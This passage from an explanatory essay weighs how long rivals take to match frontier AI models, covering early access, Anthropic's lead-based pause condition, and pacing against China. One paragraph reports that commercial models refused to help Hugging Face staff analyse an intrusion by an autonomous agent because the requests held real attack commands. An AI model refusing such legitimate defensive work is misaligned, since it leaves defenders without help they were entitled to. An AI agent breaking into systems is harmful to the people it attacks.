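Doubling the defenders' speed helps more than any extension of early access. A company that withholds a model should therefore measure how quickly its partners install repairs, as well as how many flaws they find. Early access achieves little when defenders are slow and attackers are fast. If defenders take an average of two years to protect their systems and attackers take an average of three months to obtain a substitute model, a year of early access has an 11 per cent chance of giving defenders a head start.

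Under the baseline values, early access followed by public release did best, slightly ahead of immediate release of the weights with safeguards. When Commey varied 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access in 31 per cent, controlled access in 18 per cent and minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. He chose the ranges himself, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 per cent. It did best when misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes.

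#### How far the model applies

A constant monthly chance suits theft, which could happen at any time, better than it suits a rival that has to train a new model. The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is less realistic, because both can download an open-weight model on the same day once it reaches parity. Withholding the original model then has little effect on either group, so the open-weight lag puts a rough upper limit on how long secrecy is useful, at least for groups that can run the open model.

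Some evidence suggests that restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff completed the work by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is only one case, and the refusals came from safeguards on models that were already available.

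Withholding a model also hurts the developer. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. Dario Amodei said the company had probably sacrificed a large part of a several-month lead. But Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue even when it provides no security, so a developer may prefer more restriction than is good for society.

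If a company overestimates how long attackers need to find a substitute, it keeps the model from defenders after attackers have an equivalent. If it underestimates the time, it may release the model when withholding it would still have prevented attacks. For open weights, the second mistake is usually harder to correct, because the company can end a delay at any time but cannot take back published weights.

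### Slowing down

Slowing AI development would give safety research more time, but a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. How much it can slow down and still stay ahead therefore depends on how far its rivals lag behind.

#### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments, one of which applies when Anthropic is in the lead. It has two conditions:

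- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.
- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

If both hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps this condition but adds that the company might also pause in other circumstances.

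The policy does not define "soon" or "significant" in months. If "soon" means within six months and "clear evidence" means 90 per cent confidence, the median time to parity would have to be at least 12 months, given the same spread as in the repair example. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within four or five months of one another, so Anthropic would rarely meet this standard unless its new model was an unusually large advance. The condition also concerns what competitors develop, whether or not they release it, so the relevant lag is between private models.

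If Anthropic overestimates its lead, it may delay while a competitor with weaker safeguards overtakes it. If it underestimates its lead, it may go ahead without a strong safety argument even though it had time to produce one. Anthropic makes the estimate itself, and a company that wants to continue has a commercial reason to conclude that its rivals are close. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a similar problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Williams and Freund had been concerned about losing the pause commitment, but concluded that being honest about the constraints was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow.

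#### Pacing and the lead over China

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's plan as independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually global coordination. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China.

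Amodei accepts that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This is correct if China's progress does not depend on American progress. If it partly does, a slowdown in the United States also slows China:

remaining lead = current lead − progress given up × (1 − d)

Here d is the share of an American slowdown that carries over to China. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and works at half speed for a year, giving up six months of progress. The lead shrinks to one month if d is zero and to four months if d is a half. With a lead of five to nine months and a d between zero and a half, the United States could give up anywhere from five to 18 months of progress before China caught up.

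ChinaTalk argues that d is well above zero because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It expects that limits on the computing power or methods of US laboratories would shrink the US lead but not eliminate it, and that longer delays before public release would probably preserve the true lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers the lead in months less important than the roughly ninefold US advantage in AI computing power. More computing power lets a country run more AI workers, so China could match the best US model and still be able to do less with its own. Parrack also considers what would happen if the export controls that protect this advantage failed.

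#### How large a lead is enough?

Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. Without a target, the argument for getting ahead first can justify postponing regulation indefinitely. She reports that several people in Washington nevertheless wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation to make the country more comfortable with pacing. She thinks the unease is psychological as well as technical, since many people still worry about China's supposed advantages in areas such as talent and electricity even when its models are measurably behind. She considers many of these fears exaggerated. For example, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

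One can still reasonably argue for widening the lead first, because a larger lead allows a longer slowdown and leaves more room for error in the estimate. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" to make room for pacing.

Restricting a rival's access to chips widens the lead without speeding up US development. Making US models improve faster also widens it, but worsens the problem that pacing is meant to solve. A government could commit to a specific slowdown once a named test shows a lead of, say, nine months, since no one can meet the condition that the lead be "as large as possible". It could also begin with a smaller slowdown immediately, because Amodei's limit allows some slowing at any positive lead.

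If the government overestimates its lead, it may slow down too much and fall behind. If it underestimates the lead, it gives up time it could have used for safety work. The relevant lag covers private models and broad capability, so the open-weight lag used in the repair example is only a rough guide.

### Does publishing a forecast change the outcome?

A published forecast can give defenders a reason to start earlier. Toner welcomes trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons, because these trials can give warning before the capability becomes widespread. A forecast that overestimates the lag can lead defenders to delay. A team that planned for the middle of Graham's range of six to 18 months would have been unprepared for GPT-5.5. Forecasters can reduce this danger by publishing both the median date and the date by which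 they see a 10 or 20 per cent chance of a match.

There is less evidence about the effect on rivals. They usually learn that a capability is possible from the leader's announcement, and a later estimate of when they will catch up adds little. A forecast is more likely to help them if it reveals an unannounced capability or explains the method behind it. Forecasters can leave out these details and still publish their estimated dates.

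Governments may also respond to a forecast in ways that change the lag. If a forecast of rapid catch-up leads to tighter chip controls, the match may come later than predicted. The forecaster can allow for this by giving separate probabilities of parity under the current rules and under stricter ones. Better defences, such as repairing software before a rival matches the leader's hacking ability, may limit the harm, but they don't make a forecast of parity wrong.

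### A checklist for judging an estimate

- **Match:** Which rival has to match which capability, and on whose test?
- **Dates:** Does the clock stop when the rival finishes training, when it releases the model, or when the people you are worried about can use it?
- **Evidence:** Is the number a measured lag or a forecast? If it is an average of past lags, does it include levels that nobody has matched yet?
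- **Probability:** How likely is a match before the start of the range, and how likely is one after its end?
- **Assumptions:** What does the estimate assume about chips, distillation and unreleased models?
- **Baseline:** How does it differ from a forecast that the lag will stay the same, and what justifies the difference?
- **Interests:** What does the forecaster gain if people believe it?
- **Decision:** What would you do differently if the true lag were half as long, or twice as long?
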